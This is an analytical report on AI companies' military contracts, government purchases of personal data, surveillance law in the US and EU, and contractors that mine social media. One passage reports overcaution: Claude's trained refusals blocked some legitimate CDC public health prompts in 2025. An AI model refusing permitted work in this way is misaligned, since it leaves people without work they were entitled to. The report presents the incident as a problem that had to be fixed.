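xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems in February, and has published no exceptions. Axios reported at the time that officials would insist on the same standard for Google and OpenAI.

OpenAI accepted the phrase but attached limits to it. After criticism of its first version, it published amended language in early March that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Amodei had told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He was a rival writing on the day Anthropic lost its government business, but the amendment suggests that the first version left a gap.

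Google's contract is not public, but The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that it allowed use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly included a statement that the system was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

These terms would have different effects on the analyst who wanted to profile two million people:

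| Terms | If the people are Americans | If the people are Germans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, which the Pentagon refused | Barred | Apparently allowed |
| xAI's | Allowed if lawful | Allowed if lawful |
| OpenAI's, as published in March | Barred if the surveillance is intentional | Allowed if lawful |
| Google's, as reported | Described as not intended, with no veto | Allowed if lawful |

Even the strictest of these contracts would not have protected most of X's users, who live outside the United States. The public argument was about Americans because US surveillance law and politics mostly concern them.

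### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can enforce it, but Dario Amodei is unelected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. If every supplier wrote its own rules, the installed model would determine what a commander could lawfully do.

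Michael said in a sworn statement that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. But deciding on exceptions by phone would have given the company such a role in practice, at least on the rare occasions when the department called.

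The accountability argument is stronger when applied to xAI. Few people who supported Anthropic would want Musk to decide which Americans the military may investigate. The quality of a vendor's limits depends on the vendor, and those limits can change under a new owner or strategy.

Anthropic's best argument is that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American law has mainly restricted how the government collects information. It has fewer rules on what an agency may do with information it already holds or can buy, partly because reading it all used to be too expensive. Language models can now read it for a small fraction of the cost, so surveillance that was rare because of its cost can become common without any change in the law. Congress could respond, but that may take years, and the models are already in use.

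The Pentagon also called the limits unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. It most likely still fought hard to keep them out of the contract because a written limit has to be interpreted, and it didn't want a supplier to do the interpreting. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning. An official might see running a model over public posts about a protest as ordinary, while Anthropic's lawyers might call it a breach.

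Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers had taken or were seeking the same work. Former service secretaries also filed in support, as did two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT (2026), in a joint brief.

Both arguments are partly right, because elected officials should set the limits but haven't yet set adequate ones for this technology. A vendor's refusal is a poor substitute for a statute, but in this case it made the lack of adequate limits public.

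### Enforcing terms on a closed network

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits, the company could not have checked whether the department followed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, or access, change or shut down a model after deployment. Claude's government version scores prompts for risk, but the scores stay with the customer. Anthropic would have had to rely on the department's word and learn of any breach from a leak or a news report.

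It could then have sued or stopped supplying new versions. Withholding updates hurts a customer only slowly, because the old model keeps working. After September's ruling, withholding them might also count as "denying" the product.

Refusals trained into a model work without a network connection because they are part of the weights. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this. The incident shows that trained refusals can restrict a government user, but also that they can unintentionally block legitimate work, in this case public health officials' study of disease.

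A vendor that hosts the service is in a much stronger position to enforce its terms, as Microsoft showed in September 2025. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that trained a language model on intercepted conversations, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier company review had found no evidence of a breach.

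Microsoft opened a second review and announced on September 25 that it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It said it had not looked at the customer's content. It relied on its own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, which supported parts of the press reports and included data on how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands.

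Microsoft had always had a contract term it could enforce and the ability to disable its service, but it did not act until journalists discovered how the unit was using the service. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the archive out of the Dutch data center within days of the original story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's decision therefore probably did not stop the surveillance, though it ended the company's own involvement.

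xAI has accepted any lawful use of Grok, so it would have no contract term to enforce on a classified American network. If the government runs its own copy, xAI presumably couldn't shut it off either, and few journalists can see what happens on such a network. Meta is in a similar position with Llama, as the Chinese military chatbot built on it showed.

### When the supplier's owner has influence

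Conflict-of-interest rules mostly apply to people in government. A criminal statute bars federal employees, including temporary ones, from taking part in official matters that affect their own finances. Another rule generally stops agencies from awarding contracts to companies that federal employees own, with some leeway for temporary staff. Musk was a temporary employee while leading DOGE. When Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE was using Grok on government data, ethics experts said that Musk might have violated the criminal statute if he was personally involved in the decision. No public evidence has established that he was.

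Musk left the government at the end of that month. xAI won its Pentagon award about six weeks later and its GSA deal in September, so neither rule prevented either deal. But people can have influence without holding a post. Musk had spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars on the 2024 election, then quarreled publicly with Trump in June 2025. Fortune (2025) suggested that the 42-cent GSA deal could repair the relationship. In the announcement, Musk thanked the president for making the deal possible. In January 2026 Hegseth chose a SpaceX site to announce that Grok was coming to the Pentagon's network, and in the same speech he promised to make "all appropriate data" available for AI.

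None of this proves favoritism. The Pentagon gave the same contract ceiling to four companies, and the GSA has similar deals with Google and others. Still, in a letter from Senator Ossoff's office, six senators asked Hegseth whether the department had compared Grok with other models before the announcement. The question was fair, given the doubts NSA and GSA reviewers had raised.

Procurement rules also cover organizational conflicts of interest, in which a contractor's other business could bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. These conflicts usually involve consultants, such as a firm that helps write the requirements for a contract it then bids on. Grok creates a less familiar kind of conflict, because the Defense Department has suggested that equipment buyers use it for market research. An officer choosing a launch company might ask Grok to compare SpaceX, which owns Grok, with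 its competitors.

The risk of bias is plausible. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering contentious questions, and xAI changed the model's instructions. The officer's prompts might also include a competitor's confidential prices, which would matter if SpaceX staff could read the logs. The department could address both problems by barring the use of Grok in any purchase where SpaceX or another Musk company is competing, and it has several other models that could do the comparison.

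The government also has influence over Musk. During their quarrel in 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. Since then the government has acted against another supplier, Anthropic, for refusing its demands. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars if they took effect. SpaceX sells the government rockets, satellites and now AI, and it owns a platform whose data agencies might want. If an official asked informally for more of that data than the law could compel, SpaceX would risk a great deal by refusing.

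## Data brokers and the law on bought data

US military and intelligence agencies rarely have to pressure a platform's owner for data about people, because much of it is for sale. For years, they have bought records that they would need a court order to demand. The sellers are data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal data. The law on these purchases is also relevant to Grok, because a model trained on posts is another product that an agency buys.

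### From a prayer app to military buyers

Muslim Pro, an app that had been downloaded more than 98 million times by 2020, reminds its users when to pray and shows them the direction of Mecca. It needs the phone's location for both, so users had a good reason to share it. *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps* (Cox, 2020) traced where that data went.

Muslim Pro contained code from X-Mode, an American location broker with no connection to X. X-Mode paid developers to include the code, about $1,500 a month for an app with 50,000 daily users in the United States. Cox ran Muslim Pro on a phone and recorded its network traffic. The app repeatedly sent X-Mode the phone's location, along with the time, the phone's model and the name of its Wi-Fi network.

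X-Mode had listed two defense contractors, Sierra Nevada Corporation and Systems & Technology Research, among its customers. Its lawyers told Senator Ron Wyden's office that the company sold data from phones in the United States to US military customers through contractors, but would not name the contractors or the agencies. Several app developers told Cox that they had not known about the military sales, and Muslim Pro's privacy policy did not mention X-Mode. Muslim Pro stopped sharing data with X-Mode after the article appeared.

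This is strong evidence that the supply chain existed, but it doesn't show which military unit received the prayer app's data or what the unit did with it. Later accounts, including Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, often name US Special Operations Command as the recipient. Cox, however, described the command's purchase as a separate stream of data. The command had bought licenses for Locate X, made by another company, Babel Street, in a bundle costing about $90,600. Locate X users could draw a shape on a map, see which devices had been inside it, and follow one of them elsewhere. The records carried no names, but a former Babel Street employee told Cox that the company could easily have identified people.

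According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of X-Mode Social, Inc.*, which the company settled in January 2024, X-Mode's code was in more than 300 apps and the company received over 10 billion location points a day. For two years it sold data on many Android users who had opted out of personalized advertising. At least two customers resold its data in breach of their contracts. The settlement bars X-Mode from selling data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and houses of worship.

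The FTC also charged that X-Mode had deceived people by not telling them that it sold their data to government contractors for national security purposes. That reasoning could extend to a platform whose users know that their posts train a chatbot but not that a military buys it. X could reasonably reply that X-Mode's customers received each phone's movements, while a buyer of Grok receives weights that hold almost nothing about most users.

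Brokers can also collect location data without putting code in an app. An automated auction often decides which advertisement an app shows. Resch explains in *Surveillance for Sale* that the request for bids can include the phone's advertising ID and coordinates, and that companies that lose the auction can keep this data.

### What two intelligence agencies bought

In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, told Wyden in a memo that it was paying another agency to buy location data from smartphones worldwide. The supplier did not separate American phones from foreign ones, so the DIA did this itself and kept the American records in their own database. Staff needed approval from senior officials and lawyers to search that database, and had received it five times in two and a half years.

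The internal controls seem to have had some effect, since there were only five searches. But the agency had designed those controls itself and could change them, and no judge had reviewed any of the searches.

In January 2024, Senator Ron Wyden published a letter in which the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, confirmed that the agency was buying Americans' internet records. These were netflow records, which show that one internet address connected to another, when, and how much data passed between them. They don't include the content, but they can still reveal that someone's computer contacted a suicide hotline or an abortion provider's website. Nakasone wrote that the NSA did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States. Wyden had held up the confirmation of Nakasone's successor to get this information released.

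Just Security reports that several branches of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes the content of communications. The total volume of these purchases is secret.

### Why agencies buy without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so investigators usually need a warrant, which a judge issues on a showing of probable cause, before they search someone. Buying data requires a warrant only if the purchase counts as a search.

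For decades the third-party doctrine seemed to settle the matter. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that a man could not object when the government obtained his canceled checks from his bank, because he had given the bank that information voluntarily. In 1979 it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a robbery suspect had dialed.

The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained records of the cell towers that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more about a person's life than checks did, and that the suspect had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on.

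The newest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to make Google list the phones within 150 meters around the time of the robbery. The government argued that it hadn't needed a warrant, because it looked at only two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements and he had turned on the Google feature that recorded them. The majority rejected both points, reasoning that even two hours can include a trip to a clinic or a rally, and that a person who uses an ordinary phone feature has not shared the data in the sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it". The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

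In both cases the government had demanded the records. Agencies argue that the rulings therefore don't apply to records that a company sells willingly, and the Defense Intelligence Agency took this position on *Carpenter* in its memo. Ronald Moultrie, then the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, wrote to Wyden that he knew of no law requiring a court order for data that foreign adversaries and private companies can also buy.

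Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, compares agencies buying data from brokers to paying a landlord $100 for a spare key to a tenant's home. The landlord's willingness doesn't make the search lawful. The comparison fits location data well, because people didn't mean to give it to a broker. The argument that agencies should be able to buy whatever foreign adversaries can buy also has a weakness, because a foreign buyer can't put an American on a US watchlist or charge them with a crime.

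Resch found no court that had directly decided the question. But the agencies' position is weaker than it was before June 2026, because it now rests almost entirely on their paying for the data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the ruling laid the foundation for closing the loophole but doubt that courts will close it soon. People rarely learn that an agency has bought their data, so few can sue. Immigration and Customs Enforcement also says its purchases are lawful because the records contain advertising IDs instead of phone numbers.

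A ruling against data purchases would do little for most of Muslim Pro's users, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States.

### Rules the agencies wrote for themselves

Because agencies don't need a warrant to buy data, the main limits come from the executive branch. President Reagan issued Executive Order 12333 in 1981 to set out what each intelligence agency may do, and no court supervises collection under it. Military and intelligence agencies increasingly rely on the order to buy large datasets, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense*.

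The Department of Defense applies the order through a 2016 manual, DoDM 5240.01. The manual counts information as publicly available if anyone can get it by subscription or purchase, so a feed of phone locations falls in the same category as a newspaper. Defense agencies may collect publicly available information about Americans if it serves an authorized intelligence purpose. They must consider extra safeguards if the data includes a large amount of information about Americans or is especially sensitive. They may not collect information solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest, but the word "solely" can allow collection when an analyst also has another reason.

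In a January 2022 report, declassified in June 2023, a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence found that commercially available information (CAI) was valuable for intelligence. The panel also found that CAI now covered nearly everyone in detail that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a person, and concluded that rules treating all of it as public were out of date. It found that the agencies did not know how much CAI they were buying and recommended that they make an inventory.

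The government responded in May 2024 with a policy framework for all the intelligence agencies. It calls for stronger protection of "sensitive" CAI, meaning datasets that meet either of two tests:

- They contain a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information.
- They contain more than a minimal volume of data on Americans' activities that reveals a pattern of life over time.

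Protections include limiting who has access, requiring written justifications and deleting Americans' data. But each agency decides for itself what "substantial" means and which protections to use, and the framework doesn't list location data as sensitive.

The CAI framework appears to have survived the change of administration. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, 2026, but Just Security still treated the framework as current policy that summer. The new memorandum requires national security uses of AI to respect Americans' civil liberties but does not explain how. A more detailed AI framework was due in September.

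### Attempts to close the loophole

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would need a warrant to demand. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, is pending. Neither bill would do much to restrict access to public posts, which agencies can read without a warrant.

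Bulk data became a sticking point in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, citing The New York Times, reports that the government wanted to be able to use Claude to analyze "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", including their location and web browsing. Anthropic refused. It had agreed to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), according to The Spokesman-Review, so it objected to the use of purchased data on Americans rather than to surveillance in general.

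The same newspaper reports that government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it ignored open sources. That is a good reason to buy data about adversaries, but it does not explain why an agency would need Americans' browsing records in bulk.

### What a platform can be made to hand over

Brokers don't sell people's private messages on X or Instagram, so an agency that wants those has to compel the platform to provide them. In a criminal case, investigators need a warrant to read them. For foreign intelligence, the main tool has been Section 702 of FISA, which allows agencies to make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the procedures once a year but does not review the individual targets, of whom there were 349,823 in 2025.

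Suppose the NSA targets an arms dealer in Istanbul who uses X. The NSA could direct X to hand over his direct messages, including those with a cousin in Ohio. The government calls its collection of the cousin's messages "incidental". The FBI may then search the collected messages for the cousin's name without a warrant.

The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' information in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The surveillance court had earlier called the bureau's violations of the search rules "persistent and widespread". These violations included searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors.

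The public can't tell how often X receives such demands. Slides that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 listed Facebook among the participating companies, but not Twitter. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures on national security requests, and lost.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, because members of Congress disagreed about reforms and about Trump's choice of an acting intelligence director. Collection has continued. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, orders and directives already in force remain valid until they expire, and the FISA court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. The court's latest approval runs until March 17, 2027. If Congress does nothing, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target after that, with probable cause to believe the person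 is an agent of a foreign power, which Karim might not be.

Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, want to renew the law before the new Congress takes office (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms, such as a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. As of mid-November, it was unclear whether the renewal would go into the annual defense bill.

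Supporters of Section 702 have a serious case. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, says Section 702 contributed to 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing. The warrant requirement would not affect most of that work, because it would apply only to searches about Americans.

### Is a trained model bought data?

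None of these rules was written with trained models in mind. An agency that buys an archive of X posts has bought data, but if it buys Grok, which may have been trained on the same posts, it could classify the purchase as either data or software.

The argument for treating a model's weights as software is that they don't work like a database. Nobody can look up an ordinary user's post in them, and the agency can't sort them into records, review each one and delete those it has no reason to keep, as the rules for collected information require. The argument for treating them as data is that they retain some information about people, especially prominent people and anyone whose phone number appears in hundreds of posts.

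Authorities outside the US intelligence agencies disagree about whether an AI model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. California amended its privacy law the same year to cover personal information held in AI systems that can output it, but that law doesn't bind federal agencies.

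The European board's approach is the most sensible because it makes the classification measurable. An auditor could pick 10,000 American X accounts at random and ask an offline copy of Grok for each owner's home town. Suppose Grok got 50 more right than it would by guessing from the owners' names. If X had 50 million American accounts, that rate would mean Grok held the home towns of about 250,000 people, and it would be hard to deny that this was a "substantial" volume under the 2024 framework. If Grok did no better than guessing, an agency could fairly call it software. A complete audit would also have to cover other traits.

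Using Grok involves more than the weights, and the current rules would probably treat each part differently:

| What the agency has | Probable classification |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Software, unless tests show that people's data can be extracted |
| Posts that the model fetches from X | Publicly available information |
| A purchased archive of posts | CAI, and probably sensitive if it covers many Americans |
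| A trait that the model infers about a named American | Information about an American, once an analyst records it |
| Messages that X hands over under Section 702 | Communications subject to court-approved limits |

An agency that bought the archive would therefore probably have to justify the purchase in writing and restrict access to the data. These requirements probably wouldn't apply if it bought a model trained on the archive, even though it could use the model to profile people whose posts it obtained elsewhere.

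Under the Pentagon's manual, an analyst collects information from a web page by copying or using it, but not by merely looking at it. A model that fetches 4,000 posts and writes a paragraph from them does something between the two. The sensible reading is that the agency has collected whatever the analyst relies on, but the manual doesn't settle whether it has also collected the other posts the model read.

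### Questions without a name in them

The government limits how staff search for Americans in collected communications, mainly by controlling search terms. An FBI agent who searches Section 702 data for an American's name needs a justification and approval, and the system keeps a record.

A language model can find a person without being given a name. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of an analyst who asks a model who is organizing a protest. The model matches by meaning, so it can return someone who never used the word "protest." If FBI agents searched this way, the bureau's annual count of searches could fall even while its staff read more Americans' messages.

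Other protections have the same weakness. Agencies normally replace an American's name in intelligence reports with a label such as "USP1", and a reader must request the name. A model may be able to work out the name from the surrounding details, as models did with nearly half of the speakers in Wen and Li's redacted interviews. Agencies must also delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years unless an official approves keeping it for an intelligence purpose. A model could write plausible justifications for keeping every message in the database, too many for officials to read.

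The concern is well founded, though the public doesn't know whether agencies use models in this way or what the surveillance court has required if they do. The rules can still have some effect if the model works by sending searches to a database, because the agency can log those searches and apply the same approvals to any that name an American. A better rule would be based on results instead of search terms, and would count every American whose messages the model retrieved. That would be harder to run, because staff often can't tell from an account whether its owner is American.

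These limits apply to communications that an agency has collected, so they don't cover questions that Grok answers from its weights. An analyst could ask who organizes port protests in Baltimore and get a name, which might be wrong, without triggering any search rule. If the analyst put the name in a report, the manual's rules on information about Americans would apply, but by then the person would already have come to the government's attention.

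### Are public posts just public?

The simplest defense of these practices is that people who post publicly on X want strangers to read their posts. *Chatrie* supports that defense because the Court protected data that users had not really meant to share, whereas people post publicly on purpose. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the ruling leaves open when a person has truly shared information with a company. Even so, a court would probably not protect public posts.

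The defense is weaker for other data that X holds. A user who lingers on posts about depression or blocks a relative doesn't intend anyone to see that activity. If X sold those records to an agency, a court could well find that they resemble Chatrie's location history more than a bank's copy of a customer's check.

The opposing argument is that compiling data can affect privacy even when each piece is public. A passerby could have seen any one of Timothy Carpenter's trips, but no one could have followed him everywhere for a week, and the Court gave weight to that difference. It had taken a similar view of paper records in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from a Freedom of Information Act request. Most of the entries were public at courthouses around the country, but the justices found that a single summary affected his privacy in a way the scattered records did not.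 The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for limits on surveillance, applies the same reasoning to military use of AI, which can combine posts, locations and other data to reconstruct people's habits and associations.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether reading people's posts becomes a different act when it becomes much easier. Neither side objects to an analyst reading one post, but a model can read every post by two million people and infer each person's religion, which many of them never disclosed.

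American courts have been reluctant to act on this argument when the information was public. In the late 1960s, the US Army kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists, and ran about 1,500 agents. Much of the information came from newspapers and public meetings. Activists sued, and in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court dismissed their case five to four because they had not shown that the program had harmed them specifically. Public exposure and pressure from Congress ended the program.

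The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person authorizes it or the records fall within an authorized law enforcement activity. A list of two million people's politics, inferred from their posts, would seem to violate that rule if it included Americans and no exception applied. The rule protects only citizens and permanent residents, and they would have to find out about the list before they could sue.

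The argument that the posts are public is stronger under current law, but the aggregation argument is more convincing as a reason to change the law. The intelligence community's own advisers accepted much of the aggregation argument in 2022, when they concluded that rules for public information no longer suited data covering nearly everyone.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

European law differs in that the GDPR protects personal data even after someone has made it public. Its purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Regulators judge compatibility by considering how closely the original and new purposes are related, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect them.

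In October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case that the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned being gay at a public event, and the court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for personalized advertising.

A European who posted on X in 2015 could hardly have expected to help train a model for the US military. Someone who posted after X announced that it trained Grok on posts had some warning, but not necessarily of military use. X could argue that it used the posts for a single purpose, training a general-purpose model, and that selling the model to a particular buyer is not a further use of them. That argument works only if the model's weights are anonymous, so it depends on the same measurement as the American question. The Irish inquiry into Grok's training could address the argument,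 but no regulator has publicly ruled on supplying such models to the military.

National security is the main exception to the GDPR. The EU's treaties leave it to the member states, so the GDPR does not govern what the German or French intelligence services do for that purpose. But a company can't rely on the exception merely because its customer is a security agency. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR still applies when a company transfers Europeans' data to the United States, even if American agencies may use the data for national security.

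That judgment also struck down the agreement that then covered such transfers, largely because of Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. Its replacement, the 2023 EU-US Data Privacy Framework, relies on an order in which President Biden limited American signals intelligence and gave Europeans a way to complain. The order is still in force, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*. But signals intelligence means intercepting communications and electronic signals, so the order's protections don't appear to cover data or models that an agency buys.

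## Surveillance contractors that worked from social media

Contractors were turning social media posts into products for police, armies and intelligence agencies long before xAI sold Grok to the Pentagon. Because most did not own a platform, they licensed posts, scraped them (copied them automatically from websites) or got them through someone else's app, and a platform that objected could try to cut them off.

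### Dataminr and the firehose

Dataminr, which started in New York in 2009, scans public sources for signs of breaking events and sends its customers alerts. It pays X for the firehose, the full stream of public posts, and scrapes other platforms. Police forces and military commands use First Alert, the version for governments, to choose topics and places and get notified when something happens there. Dataminr has told police that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1% of the data it takes in each day, according to The Intercept (2025).

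In the spring of 2016, Twitter made Dataminr stop serving US intelligence agencies. Twitter did not announce this, and The Wall Street Journal broke the story in May. Twitter apparently worried about seeming too close to the agencies, according to ABA Journal's *Twitter reportedly bars US intelligence agencies from service that mines posts*. In a statement to InformationWeek for *Twitter Blocks US Spy Agencies' Access To Dataminr*, Twitter said it had never authorized anyone to sell its data to an intelligence agency for surveillance. But the agencies had been getting Dataminr's alerts, so either Twitter had not known or it had not considered them surveillance.

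The companies and the agencies also had financial ties. Twitter owned about 5% of Dataminr. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, remained an investor in Dataminr after the cut-off, as Privacy International noted in *Twitter Bars Intelligence Agencies From Using Analytics Service*.

Within months the FBI, which is both a police force and an intelligence agency, had its own Dataminr contract. IBTimes UK's *FBI now has access to data that Twitter refused to hand over* reported in November 2016 that the contract appeared to break Twitter's ban on using its data to track users. Dataminr replied that its product did not enable surveillance, but did not explain how the FBI's contract differed from the CIA's.

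In December the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) appeared to win a broader commitment after discovering that fusion centers, where federal and local police share intelligence, were using Dataminr. Twitter (2016) replied in a letter that it strictly prohibited using its data for surveillance. According to the ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers' Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool*, Dataminr closed the centers' accounts and would stop providing surveillance tools to any government customer.

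The commitment depended on what counted as surveillance, and Dataminr kept its police customers. The Intercept (2020) reported in July 2020 that police were using Dataminr's alerts to follow the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Emails that The Intercept (2023) obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request show that the US Marshals Service received alerts with the times and places of abortion rights demonstrations. Los Angeles police later used Dataminr to follow protests about the war in Gaza.

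The arrangement continued after Musk bought Twitter. In July 2023 a Dataminr representative told the Secret Service that the company still had real-time access to every public tweet, and that dozens of law enforcement customers had accepted the same terms. The Secret Service replied that law enforcement was "the whole point" of its contract. The Intercept's *Elon Musk Fought Government Surveillance* (2024) published the exchange soon after X finally lost Twitter's lawsuit over the secrecy of national security requests. X had pursued that lawsuit while selling data that supported other government surveillance.

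The emails come from the agencies' own files, so they are strong evidence of what Dataminr sent to agencies, but they are weaker evidence about its software. The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* (2020) cites former insiders who said that human analysts constantly running keyword searches did much of the work Dataminr credited to AI. Language models can now do that work, so the product may since have become as automated as Dataminr advertised.

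### What defense agencies buy now

In August 2026 the Air Force awarded Dataminr a contract worth up to $317.8 million, running to June 2031. That is more than one and a half times the ceiling on xAI's 2025 award. The department initially committed $46.5 million, according to the official notice in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon awards $318M contract for Dataminr alerting services technology* that the Air Force expects the service to expand across the whole Department of Defense.

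The Air Force had asked for a commercial subscription that monitors many public sources and sends alerts in near real time. The newest version of First Alert uses AI agents to look for corroborating data, describe how an event is developing and predict what will happen over the next few hours. An accompanying app combines the alerts, which draw on public posts, with government data in Foundry, Palantir's data platform.

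The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, also planned in September 2026 to buy 50 licenses for the new version, with an option for 21 more. It intended to negotiate only with Dataminr, according to Sweetspot's *Dataminr, Inc. First Alert Advanced*. Poulson's *Fort Meade's new contract monitoring Twitter* describes a Dataminr contract for Fort Meade, the Maryland base where the NSA has its headquarters. Many other organizations work at the base, so its name alone does not identify the user.

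The department can therefore already follow X without Grok, and it received eight offers for the Air Force contract.

### Geofeedia

Geofeedia, a Chicago company, let customers draw a shape on a map and see the public posts made inside it. It had agreements with Twitter, Facebook and Instagram for the data. By its own count, it had more than 500 police and public safety agencies as customers. In-Q-Tel had invested in it.

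The ACLU of California exposed the arrangement in October 2016, after requesting records from dozens of police departments. Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, described emails in which Geofeedia advertised its special access to the platforms and claimed "great success" in covering the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown. In a case study, Geofeedia described how Baltimore police ran photographs from social media through face recognition during the 2015 unrest over Freddie Gray's death and arrested people in the crowd who had outstanding warrants.

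Instagram and Facebook ended Geofeedia's access in September, after the ACLU showed them its findings. Twitter suspended access on the day the ACLU published them. Facebook told Engadget that Geofeedia had seen only data people chose to make public. Geofeedia laid off about half of its staff within weeks.

Geofeedia is the clearest example of platforms effectively cutting off a contractor's access to data. Its product depended on licensed feeds and lost most of its value when they stopped. But the platforms had not audited how Geofeedia was marketing their data, and they acted only after a civil liberties group did so.

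### How the bans changed

In March 2017 Facebook explicitly barred developers from using Facebook or Instagram data to build surveillance tools (Roberts, 2017, *Facebook Warns Firms Not to Build Surveillance Tools*). Meta's current terms keep the ban and define surveillance to include processing data about people or groups for "law enforcement or national security purposes". Meta therefore forbids outside developers to analyze its platforms' data for the army but lets the army use Llama 4, which Meta trained partly on public posts. These policies are consistent only if Llama 4's weights contain too little information about individuals to count as platform data.

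Twitter weakened its ban on using its data for surveillance between 2017 and 2020. Its *Developer Agreement* (2017) barred public bodies and their contractors from using the data for surveillance, and separately barred any public body whose main mission included gathering intelligence, with no exceptions. By March 2020, the surveillance ban in Twitter's *Developer Agreement and Policy* (2020) applied "unless explicitly approved otherwise by Twitter in writing". Twitter added this exception more than two years before Musk bought the company, although people sometimes blame him for it.

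X (2025) updated the agreement in October 2025 and kept the exception. Without written approval, developers may not use posts to gather intelligence, track users, monitor protests or profile people by politics or religion. A company serving any government body must tell X who the customer is and what it will do with the data, and X can veto the customer. X's enterprise license, last updated in December 2025, has the same rules. It also lets X audit a licensee about once a year and end the license immediately if the licensee breaks the rules.

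Both documents also forbid supplying X's data to a government body whose main mission includes surveillance or intelligence, and neither includes a written exception to this ban. One clause of the enterprise license gives the license's restrictions priority over anything in an individual order about the customer's application. But a later clause gives signed orders priority over the license, so a lawyer could argue that X can lift the ban in a private order.

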